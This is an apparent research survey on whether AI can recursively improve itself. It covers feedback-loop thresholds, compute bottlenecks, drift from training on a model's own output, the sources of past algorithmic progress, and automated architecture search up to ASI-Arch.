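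When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. They assume that both efficiency and effort triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across models, multiplying training compute by 2.7 goes with a rise of about 6.5 points, and they assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute. The remaining factor is how much one more point of capability raises research productivity, and it must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from the older model to the newer made its research 15 percent more productive.

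They estimate that the actual gain in productivity is 9 percent a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which matches 9 percent a point compounded over 16 points. At 15 percent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

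Several of these inputs are weak. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and staff reported it for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also covers only human tasks, which are just part of research. The likely overestimate and the narrow scope both suggest that the true value is below 9 percent. However, 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points may have been worth more than the early ones.

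The 15 percent threshold is as uncertain as the 9 percent estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that run from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. With the tenfold figure, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which the calibration leaves out. If effort were growing fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 23 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. The claim that it is getting stronger has better support than the claim that it is not yet self-sustaining,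 because a plausible change to a single input can put the estimate above the threshold.

### Why an acceleration can end

Elasticities change, so a loop that passes the threshold today may fall below it later. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and describe two causes.

One cause of a plateau is a low ceiling. If a kernel already reaches 50 percent of the speed that the chip allows, further improvements can at most double its speed. Its elasticity has to fall as it approaches the limit. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have far to go.

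The other cause is a component that AI doesn't improve. Training a model might require two processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, the overall efficiency A satisfies

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both processes start with an efficiency of 1, so the total cost is 2 and A is 0.5. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the cost falls to 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and A rises to 0.91, only 1.8 times its starting value. A thousandfold gain almost doubles A, but no gain in A₂ alone can fully double it, because the cost of the first process stays at 1. The tenfold gain also reduces the elasticity of A with respect to A₂ from 0.5 to 0.09. The feedback loop runs through A₂'s effect on A, so it loses more than four fifths of its strength.

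Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time and compute, as in making a trained model run faster, and least where it takes a lot, as in designing architectures. A program can time a kernel in seconds, but an architecture's advantage may not show until after a large training run. This is a problem for the strong hypothesis, because its best example of a step change, the transformer, is an architecture. Cunningham and colleagues do allow for spillovers. For instance, a system built only to optimize benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help everywhere.

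### Thirty doublings

If small gains multiply, an AI might become far more capable without step changes. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, lists about 30 levels at which an AI could improve itself, among them processor speed, specialized chips, learning, code and the number of copies. He assumes that there is no recursion and that returns diminish at every level, so each level provides only a twofold gain. Thirty doublings multiply to 2³⁰, or just over a billion. He concludes that a weak form of superintelligence could arise without recursive self-improvement.

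This result depends on the assumption that the levels are independent. Turchin supports it with computer chess, where adding processor cores soon stops helping, but the effect of more cores multiplies with the effect of faster ones. The effects multiply because every core runs faster. In a system with 30 components that each account for a thirtieth of the total cost, making every component twice as efficient only halves the total. The same 30 doublings that gave a factor of a billion now give a factor of 2, or 1.94 if one component does not improve.

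In AI development, some gains multiply and others add. An algorithm that needs half as many operations and a kernel that runs each operation in half the time together make training four times as fast. When two kernels speed up different operations, the time they save only adds. Across the industry, some factors clearly multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, estimates that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together these raise effective compute about elevenfold a year. But there are only three factors, and one of them, spending, is not an improvement in AI design.

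Even gains that multiply can level off. If successive improvements are worth 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain approaches about 21 percent, however many improvements follow. If they shrink more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of the first and so on, there is no ceiling, but the first thousand improvements only about double the system's performance. Smaller gains are also harder to confirm. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games to verify that a new version plays 1 percent better, and by ordinary statistics an edge half as large takes four times as many games.

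*The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, makes a more careful case for accumulation. Drexler describes AI research as a network of tools for coding, tuning, preparing data and tracking experiments. Each tool removes some friction, the gains compound, and AI systems increasingly build the tools. No single system has to redesign itself. He grants that relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, but says breaking all of them would mean a revolution. That agrees with the arithmetic of A₁ and A₂. His route to fast progress requires improvement in nearly every part of research, including those where results are expensive to check.

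Step changes matter here because they can replace a bottleneck that small gains cannot remove. The transformer, for example, removed the need to process tokens one at a time during training, as recurrent networks do. In the equation, this is like replacing the term 1/A₁ with a different, smaller one. A new design also comes with untuned settings and unwritten kernels, which leave room for more incremental gains. Turchin describes the same alternation, in which "revolutions" in architecture produce most of the gains, are crucial for recursion, and open up new possibilities for gradual "evolution". He adds that the number of very strong architectural changes may be finite. His billionfold total therefore suggests that one round of small gains could add up to a large improvement, but gives no reason to expect another round.

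### Whether chips hold the researchers back

Even an AI that could improve every component would need chips to test its ideas. The dispute over compute bottlenecks is about what happens when the number of AI researchers grows enormously but the supply of chips for their experiments does not.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above one, clever researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing experiments better. If it is below one, research effort hits a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, with both inputs equally important and starting at 1, effort follows the formula

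1/effort = 0.5/compute + 0.5/labor

This is the two-component equation again. A million times more labor with the same chips can at most double research effort.

Once AI has fully replaced human researchers, the conditions for explosive growth depend on σ. Let φ be the elasticity of new improvements with respect to the existing quality of algorithms, and λ their elasticity with respect to research effort. When σ is above one, growth explodes if φ + λ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. When σ is below one, explosive growth requires φ > 1, which they consider implausible because growth would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

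The estimates of σ come from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used more of it per employee. In the baseline calculation, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with about 2.6 percent more compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means compute and researchers are good substitutes. The alternative calculation replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

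We can't tell from the data which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for the same company and year, with 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

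Two reports from 2025, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, start from fully automated AI research and work out the conditions for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, both reports measure research effort in a single unit. In such a model, a shortage of chips for experiments can appear only as a lower return to research. Tadepalli objects instead to the implication that enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a strong one. For example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

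Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a chip delivers on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires the return on each to exceed one. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations that draw values from these uncertainties.

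That figure is not a forecast of strong recursive self-improvement, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which are the subject of the dispute. It also keeps all elasticities constant, so it cannot represent the ceilings and neglected components that end a spurt. These simplifications partly explain why Tadepalli finds an explosion about as likely as not, whereas Cunningham and colleagues, who measure the loop at its present strength, find it too weak. Both calculations are limited by missing data on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. In Tadepalli's simulations, the share that explode rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

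Training compute could also be a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only while A is smaller than T, and with T fixed, capability stops at T². A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could not get the larger gains from step changes whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing and they were looking for them. An AI with fixed compute would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. In practice, the supply of chips will also grow, since more capable models bring in revenue that pays for more of them, although that feedback loop is slower.

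### Delay and hardening

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds time to the loop. His central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a / h

Here a is the percentage by which a small step in AI capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after evaluation, integration and training, and h is the percentage by which the same step makes further progress harder. If a step could raise productivity by 10 percent, half of that gain reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 4 percent harder, then R is (0.5 × 10)/4 = 1.25. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle when R is above one and die out when it is below one. A swap test detects roughly whether a is positive, whereas R > 1 is closer to Sunehag's criterion, because it requires the improver to improve faster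 than the problem gets harder.

More staff or chips can speed up progress without changing R, because in the basic model they scale the feedback and the increasing difficulty of further progress equally. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that R exceeds one. A loop whose R has just risen above one may also look like ordinary acceleration for some time.

Because a gain returns through the next system only after a delay τ, the amplified gains cannot grow at a rate above ln(R)/τ, however large the research effort. With R at 1.25 and a delay of half a year, they take at least 19 months to double. Shortening the cycle would help, but Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed have to wait for ever larger experiments to finish, and that building better chips takes physical work.

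Hardening determines how long the amplification lasts. In Burtsev's example, h = β/(X − x), where x is current capability, X is the limit of the present research paradigm, and β sets how steeply difficulty rises. With β = 2, X = 1 and a realized gain, χ × a, of 5, R is 2.5 at x = 0. It falls to 1.25 halfway to the limit and to 0.5 at x = 0.8, so the loop stops amplifying well before capability reaches the limit. If a breakthrough then raises X from 1 to 2, R jumps to 3 and a new episode begins.

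A brief period with R above one can still speed up progress. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R rises modestly above one and drops back before AI reaches his illustrative threshold for human-level performance, but the system still crosses that threshold after about 13 years instead of 24. Even if R never exceeds one, the system gets there in about 21 years. He chose the parameters to show different kinds of behavior, so the specific years mean little.

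His model also extends to several laboratories that learn from each other. If each of two laboratories has an internal reproduction number of 0.7 and passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other, the combined number is 1.1, but neither laboratory would find the self-amplifying loop by studying only its own work.

The model doesn't explain where breakthroughs come from, since X jumps only when the modeler changes it. The strong hypothesis requires AI to find breakthroughs one after another. A high R within one paradigm doesn't show that AI can do this, because an AI can get better at using up the current paradigm without getting better at finding the next one.

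### Training on a model's own output

A more basic objection is that a system cut off from the outside world cannot tell an improvement from any other change. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) prove a version of this for language models that learn by imitating their own output.

Call the current model's probability distribution over texts Q and its successor's S. If the successor trains on an unlimited supply of text from Q, its average loss is

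loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖S)

The entropy H(Q) measures how unpredictable Q's text is, and it does not depend on the successor. D(Q‖S) measures the discrepancy between the distributions Q and S, and it is zero only when they are the same, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

A copy made from limited samples tends to be worse than the original. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ. In a simple model where each generation adopts the frequencies found in N samples from the last, expected diversity shrinks by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 100 samples, half is gone after 69 generations. This shows one way quality can decay, but it doesn't predict how fast a language model would get worse, because real neural networks don't learn by copying frequencies.

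A small amount of outside data can prevent the drift. Suppose each generation mixes its predecessor's distribution with a fixed outside one. If the outside share shrinks towards zero as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a hundredth of the original discrepancy remains after 99 generations. If the share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half the discrepancy always remains. Preventing drift depends on the cumulative amount of outside correction, so a small share of human-written text in a training set doesn't by itself mean the model will drift.

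The proof assumes that imitation is the only goal and that nothing selects among the outputs. Few proposals for self-improvement fit that description. A chess program can generate all its own games, but the rules of the game determine who won. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs no matter how confident the model is, and a timer measures a program's speed. Zenil and colleagues count all of these as outside signals, even when no human is involved. AlphaZero, which Genewein and colleagues cite, reached superhuman play in chess and Go by training on its own games, with its basic design unchanged.

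Zenil and colleagues say that real self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", which they define as building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models. They include neural networks that do this, so their objection does not fully apply to a language model that writes a program, runs it and keeps it only if it passes independent tests.

Information theory also allows a closed system to make discoveries. Under the data-processing inequality, a computation's output can't contain more information about an unknown part of the world than its inputs did. Zenil and colleagues stress that this limits the total but doesn't measure how much of it a system has extracted. A large number already implies its factors, for example, but finding them can take a long computation and be useful. A faster algorithm for multiplying matrices is a discovery of this kind, and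 an AI could find it and prove it correct without new data.

The objection is stronger when the evaluator must improve as well. A fixed test, such as winning at chess, supports improvement at a fixed task. A system that is supposed to get better at everything needs increasingly hard tests, and if it writes them itself, they may increasingly just confirm its own judgments. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement, which may stall or degenerate if good enough feedback can't keep pace. They mention iterated amplification, which breaks a hard task into parts that weaker systems can handle, as one possible answer. But the decisive outside test of a new architecture is a large-scale training run, and an AI that needs many such runs is again limited by the shortage of chips.

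## How past algorithmic progress was made

Human researchers also had to judge new designs with a limited number of chips, so their record is the natural baseline for an AI. An AI that only tunes existing designs could make large gains if most human progress came from many increments, but if most came from a few step changes, it would be repeating the less productive part of the researchers' work.

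### The parts of a 22,000-fold gain

Anson Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the total in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to results from hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023, and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given performance had fallen about 22,000-fold. People usually summarize this as threefold progress a year, although 22,000-fold over eleven years is closer to 2.5-fold a year. This kind of fit can't show which inventions produced the gain.

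In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of algorithmic progress by experimenting on a small transformer with 3.6 million weights. They swapped one component at a time between its older and newer versions. For each version, they tried several learning rates and recorded how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

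Most swaps made little difference. A newer activation function, the nonlinear step between a layer's matrix multiplications, gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave a gain of 1.44. The choice among three learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5 percent. Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main operation instead of after it gave a larger gain of 1.87.

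These gains don't multiply as the usual accounting assumes. Gundlach and colleagues also reverted four components together, producing a transformer close to the 2017 original. Multiplying the gains from the single swaps would make the modern version 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured advantage was only 1.33 times. They attribute the gap to how well the parts of a design suit each other. An old component can do worse in a modern model than it did among the components of its own time, so testing one component at a time overstates what its replacement contributed. For the same reason, twenty-five separately measured gains of 10 percent might come to much less than the elevenfold improvement that multiplication gives.

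Including the move from recurrent networks to transformers raised the total to 7.9 at the scale of these experiments, around 10¹⁵ operations. Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies for three things they had not tested: a factor of 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Multiplying 7.9 by these three factors gives about 76, and 22,000 is about 290 times as large.

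### Gains that grow with compute

Most of the shortfall disappears if the value of some inventions depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before them, at a range of small sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer therefore raised the exponent by a third, while refinements since 2017 barely changed it. As a result, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. It reaches a factor of 352 at the largest budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations.

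The other gain that grew with scale came from changing the ratio of training text to model size. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the model, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Given ten times the compute, the Kaplan rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the training text 1.9 times longer, while the Chinchilla rule gives factors of 2.8 and 3.5. At 2023 compute budgets, the correction produced a 3.7-fold gain.

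Inventions whose value doesn't depend on scale add a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Measured in doublings, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total, the Chinchilla ratio for about 16 percent and everything else for about 12 percent.

The Chinchilla ratio is hard to classify as either tuning or a step change. It is a setting that anyone with enough compute could have found by tuning, but the benefit of correcting it grows with scale, as the benefit of a step change does. Researchers could also make this gain only once, because further adjustment could improve little after they had corrected the ratio.

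The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the factor of 352 is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents were up to a quarter larger or smaller, with the curves still matching the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain would lie anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho finds the case for scale dependence plausible but is reluctant to rely heavily on one study. An earlier study of speech models provides some independent support, as it also found a steeper exponent for transformers. In every variant of the calculation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, the transformer and the Chinchilla ratio together make up most of the gain, so the concentration of progress in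 these two changes is better established than its total size.

Scale dependence also means that measured algorithmic efficiency can grow smoothly without a steady supply of new ideas. Suppose a laboratory discovers nothing new and trains mixture-of-experts transformers with exponentially growing compute. Its algorithms will seem to get 63 percent more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. If the baseline is an ordinary transformer, they stay twice as efficient every year, so the measured growth rate is zero.

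*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from the research organization Forethought, estimates the algorithmic gain from 2017 to 2025 using figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper. It puts the gain at 21,400-fold with the real growth in compute, but only 155-fold if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. The transformer accounts for nearly all of the 155-fold gain. Mixture-of-experts may be another change whose benefit grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat its benefit as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰, with the gain increasing with compute in both.

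### Yearly rates and the part played by data

Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from barely above 1× to 60×, partly because they measure different things. Ho now guesses that progress is about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included. He concedes that his 2024 model was seriously flawed because it assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates only how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Matching a capability can take much less compute than reaching it first, because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's output without counting the larger model's compute.

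*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates the effects of better models from those of better training text. Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
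|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× (updated interval 1.5× to 64×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 1.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Model recipes alone, 2019–2025 | 1.24× |
| Patel and Han | Text alone, 2019–2025 | 1.51× |
| Patel and Han | Both together, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
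| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training | 10× (80 percent interval 2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025, including later stages of training | 16× to 60× |

Cunningham and colleagues quote a frontier rate of 2.5× from Gundlach's work, but the current version of Gundlach's paper gives 2.1×. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the extrapolation.

Patel and Han estimated that better text gave a 12.0× gain over the whole period and better model recipes gave 3.7×. Here too, multiplying the separate gains doesn't give the joint gain. Their product is about 44×, but the joint rate of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15×. The result agrees with Millidge (2025), who argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data had driven most of what people call algorithmic progress. Much of the work on data consists of extracting, filtering and mixing text,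 which changes neither the architecture nor the learning algorithm.

The experiment probably understates the value of model research. Patel and Han point out that many changes to models were valuable because they kept large training runs from failing, and runs of 10¹⁹ operations are too small to benefit. Careful data filtering may also matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. None of the pretraining estimates includes the move to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and a co-author estimated that early reasoning models improved results on some benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. Reasoning could therefore be another step change, but no one has measured how its benefit varies with scale, the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

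### The record for training to GPT-2's level

Between 2019 and 2026, the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold, which is the best evidence that incremental changes can add up to a large gain. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so this gain excludes the switch to transformers, the largest step change of the past decade. It is also much larger than we would expect from operation counts, since Gundlach's small-scale rate of 1.5× a year compounds to only 17-fold over seven years.

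Part of the explanation is that training time and the number of operations are different measures. Faster kernels, and chips that spend less time idle, shorten a run without reducing the operations in it. A fixed target also encourages engineers to tune every setting to one model size and one level of loss. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller measure would include performance on practical tasks and the effect of scale. The 700-fold figure shows how far people can optimize one small training run, and some of the tricks may be useless in a large one.

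The measured speedup from a single change limits how much of the total gain it can explain. Muon, a matrix-based optimizer from 2024, is a good candidate for a large contribution. Published claims put its speedup over AdamW as high as twofold, and Wen and Hall measured about 1.3-fold on models with 100 million weights. On a logarithmic scale, a twofold speedup would be 11 percent of a 700-fold gain and a 1.3-fold speedup would be 4 percent, so Muon can't account for most of the gain. Even the higher figure leaves a factor of 350 for everything else, equivalent to about sixty gains of 10 percent if their effects multiplied perfectly. Some other change may have been large, but the record is at least compatible with a long accumulation of modest ones.

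### Advances that shrank in fair comparisons

Counting published inventions would greatly exaggerate the number of incremental improvements. Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase, on models with about 220 million weights (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*). Most of the reported gains disappeared or were no larger than the variation between runs with different random starting points. One explanation they considered was that the gains had depended on details of the inventors' own code.

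Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer proposals in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They compared 19 modifications with an unmodified baseline, using models with 1.2 billion weights trained on 23 billion tokens of text and tested on twelve benchmarks. Seven modifications made no detectable difference, six made the model worse and six seemed to make it better. Only two of those six remained after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons. One, HybridNorm, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion weights. The other, Softpick, changes one line of the attention formula so that weak connections between tokens become exactly zero. It raised average accuracy from 48.3 to 49.2 percent.

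Wen and Hall traced some of the claimed advantage of new optimizers to poorly tuned baselines. Several inventors had compared their optimizer with AdamW at a learning rate copied from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Changing that one number made AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, so a claimed twofold speedup could come entirely from the choice of learning rate. Wen and Hall instead tuned every optimizer's settings one at a time until no further change helped, and did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data. In this comparison, the best optimizers' speedup over AdamW shrank to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights.

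Unequal tuning can hide a real gain as well. AdamW and the similar optimizer Lion both use weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW works best with a value near 0.1 and Lion with one near 0.6, so a test that gave both the same value would put one of them at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues used one recipe for all their models without tuning it for each, so the recipe may have caused some of the failures, including the breakdown of HybridNorm.

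A change can be useful without being a step change. For example, the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, trained it with a variant of the Muon optimizer.

### What small experiments miss and what they mistake

A laboratory that runs only small experiments can miss an important change, as the Chinchilla ratio shows. Under the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules perform almost equally well between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, so a laboratory that compared them there would have seen little reason to switch. At 10²³ operations, the same formula gives a roughly sevenfold gain from switching to Chinchilla. The transformer would have been harder to miss because it already had a clear lead at 10¹⁵ operations, though a laboratory testing it at that scale would have underestimated its gain by a factor of about fifty.

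Some methods have no effect on a small model. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced the reasoning models, strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Ho suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2. The ranking of methods can change even between 1.2 and 3 billion weights. In Zhao's tests, one combination of two standard components was indistinguishable from the baseline at the smaller size but came first at the larger.

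Small experiments also make tuning look like discovery, as the twofold gain from tuning AdamW's learning rate shows. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text improved results at low compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. According to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

Comparing designs by loss alone can also make them look more similar than they are. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of attention that replaces the usual formula with a simpler one. The loss rose by only 2.4 percent, but accuracy on the benchmarks fell by 16 percentage points.

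More compute makes a step change easier to recognize. Forethought argues that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM clearly enough with today's compute that people would notice without careful tuning. Growing compute budgets may therefore have helped people find step changes as well as benefit from them.

### What the record leaves open about AI researchers

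Two step changes in eleven years, counting the Chinchilla ratio, are too few to establish a rate. If such changes occur at random at a constant average rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from one every 45 years to two every three years. This range is too wide to show clearly that an AI is ahead of human researchers if it finds one step change next year, or behind them if it finds none in five years.

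The historical record can't show how quickly algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing, because compute has never stopped growing. The simplest reading is that past progress would have been much slower with fixed compute, so an AI with a fixed supply of chips should expect slow progress too. Forethought points out that the same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. If each level of compute makes a new set of inventions worthwhile, researchers may have barely explored the set available at today's level, and the size of that set can't be inferred from the size of earlier ones.

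The history also provides almost no evidence about whether improvements compound. Until very recently, people made nearly all the improvements, and better language models did little to make them better researchers. Instead, the number of researchers grew, and they had more chips.

An AI might also divide its effort differently from human researchers. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training text look like ones an automated researcher could find by testing, for example by training models on different selections of text and comparing them. An AI could then speed up improvements in training text, the largest source of small-scale progress in Patel and Han's experiment, without finding a new architecture. Ho suspects that architectures with large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already.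 That argument depends on how thoroughly people have searched, which is hard to judge from published papers because they contain little about designs that researchers dropped after one bad result on a small model.

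## Automated search for architectures and learning algorithms

An automated search can log every design it tests, so researchers can count the improvements in a set of designs and measure their size more directly than they can from published papers.

### The search loop

Every automated search has a space of designs, a proposer that picks designs from it, a test that takes little compute, and a selection rule that determines which results shape the next proposals. In the simplest case, the space is a range of learning rates, the proposer picks values at random, the test is a short training run, and the rule keeps the value with the lowest loss. More elaborate searches use an evolutionary algorithm, which modifies the best designs so far, or a language model that reads earlier results and writes new code.

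The compute needed to test each design limits how many designs a search can try. With 10,000 chip-hours, a search can test ten designs at 1,000 chip-hours each, or 2,000 designs on a small model that trains in five chip-hours. Researchers usually choose the small model and accept the risk that the ranking of designs won't hold at a larger scale.

A wider space is also harder to search, because most of the programs in it don't work. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) found in a preliminary experiment that giving every operation in a network its own set of alternatives created up to about 10⁹⁰ designs. They made whole blocks of the network interchangeable instead, which keeps the search manageable but fixes the overall form of any design it can find.

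### Early searches and their products

The modern line of work began in 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used a recurrent network to propose designs for neural networks. They trained each proposed network and used its accuracy as the reward for training the recurrent network. According to Jeong and colleagues, the designs were competitive with hand-made ones, but the search used a very large amount of computation. Later methods reduced the computation by training one large network that contains all the candidates and scoring each candidate as a part of it.

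In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much sophisticated methods for proposing architectures contributed. On two standard benchmarks, random search did at least as well as a leading search method. This suggested that much of the credit belonged to the people who had designed search spaces full of reasonable networks.

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, removed most of that human contribution. It evolved complete learning programs from basic mathematical operations. On small image tasks, it reinvented two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, a method researchers had known for decades.

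Two later Google searches started from designs that already worked. Primer (2021) evolved variants of the transformer and found two useful changes. One squares the output of a common activation function, and the other adds a small convolution, an operation that mixes neighboring positions, to attention. Its developers reported that Primer could cut training compute fourfold and that its advantage grew as compute increased. A search over short programs produced the optimizer Lion (2023), which stores one running average per weight where AdamW stores two, and uses only the sign of each computed update.

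The search results that lasted are mostly single parts that engineers can put into an existing design. NVIDIA used Primer's squared activation in its Nemotron language models. Google reported using Lion in its search-advertising system, but AdamW is still the standard for language models. EfficientNet, an image-recognition network that people scaled up from a base network found by search, became popular, while the intricate image networks from the first searches fell out of use.

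Swish is probably the most widely used product of automated search in language models. An automated search at Google selected this activation function in 2017, although researchers had already proposed it by hand. It is part of SwiGLU, which Llama and many other models use. In Gundlach's experiments, a newer activation function brought only a small gain.

### ASI-Arch and linear attention

In ASI-Arch, language models propose the designs, write the code and analyze the results. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,773 experiments the system ran on linear attention, a family of substitutes for standard attention that need less compute.

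Linear attention avoids comparing every pair of tokens by storing information in a matrix M of fixed size. Each token supplies a value v to store and a key k under which to store it. DeltaNet, the human-made design that served as the starting point and main baseline, updates the matrix like this:

M_new = M_old + β(v − M_old k)kᵀ

M_old k is what the memory currently returns for the key, so the bracket contains the error in that output. β sets how much of the error to correct. The computation per token stays constant however long the text is, but a memory of fixed size eventually overwrites some of its contents.

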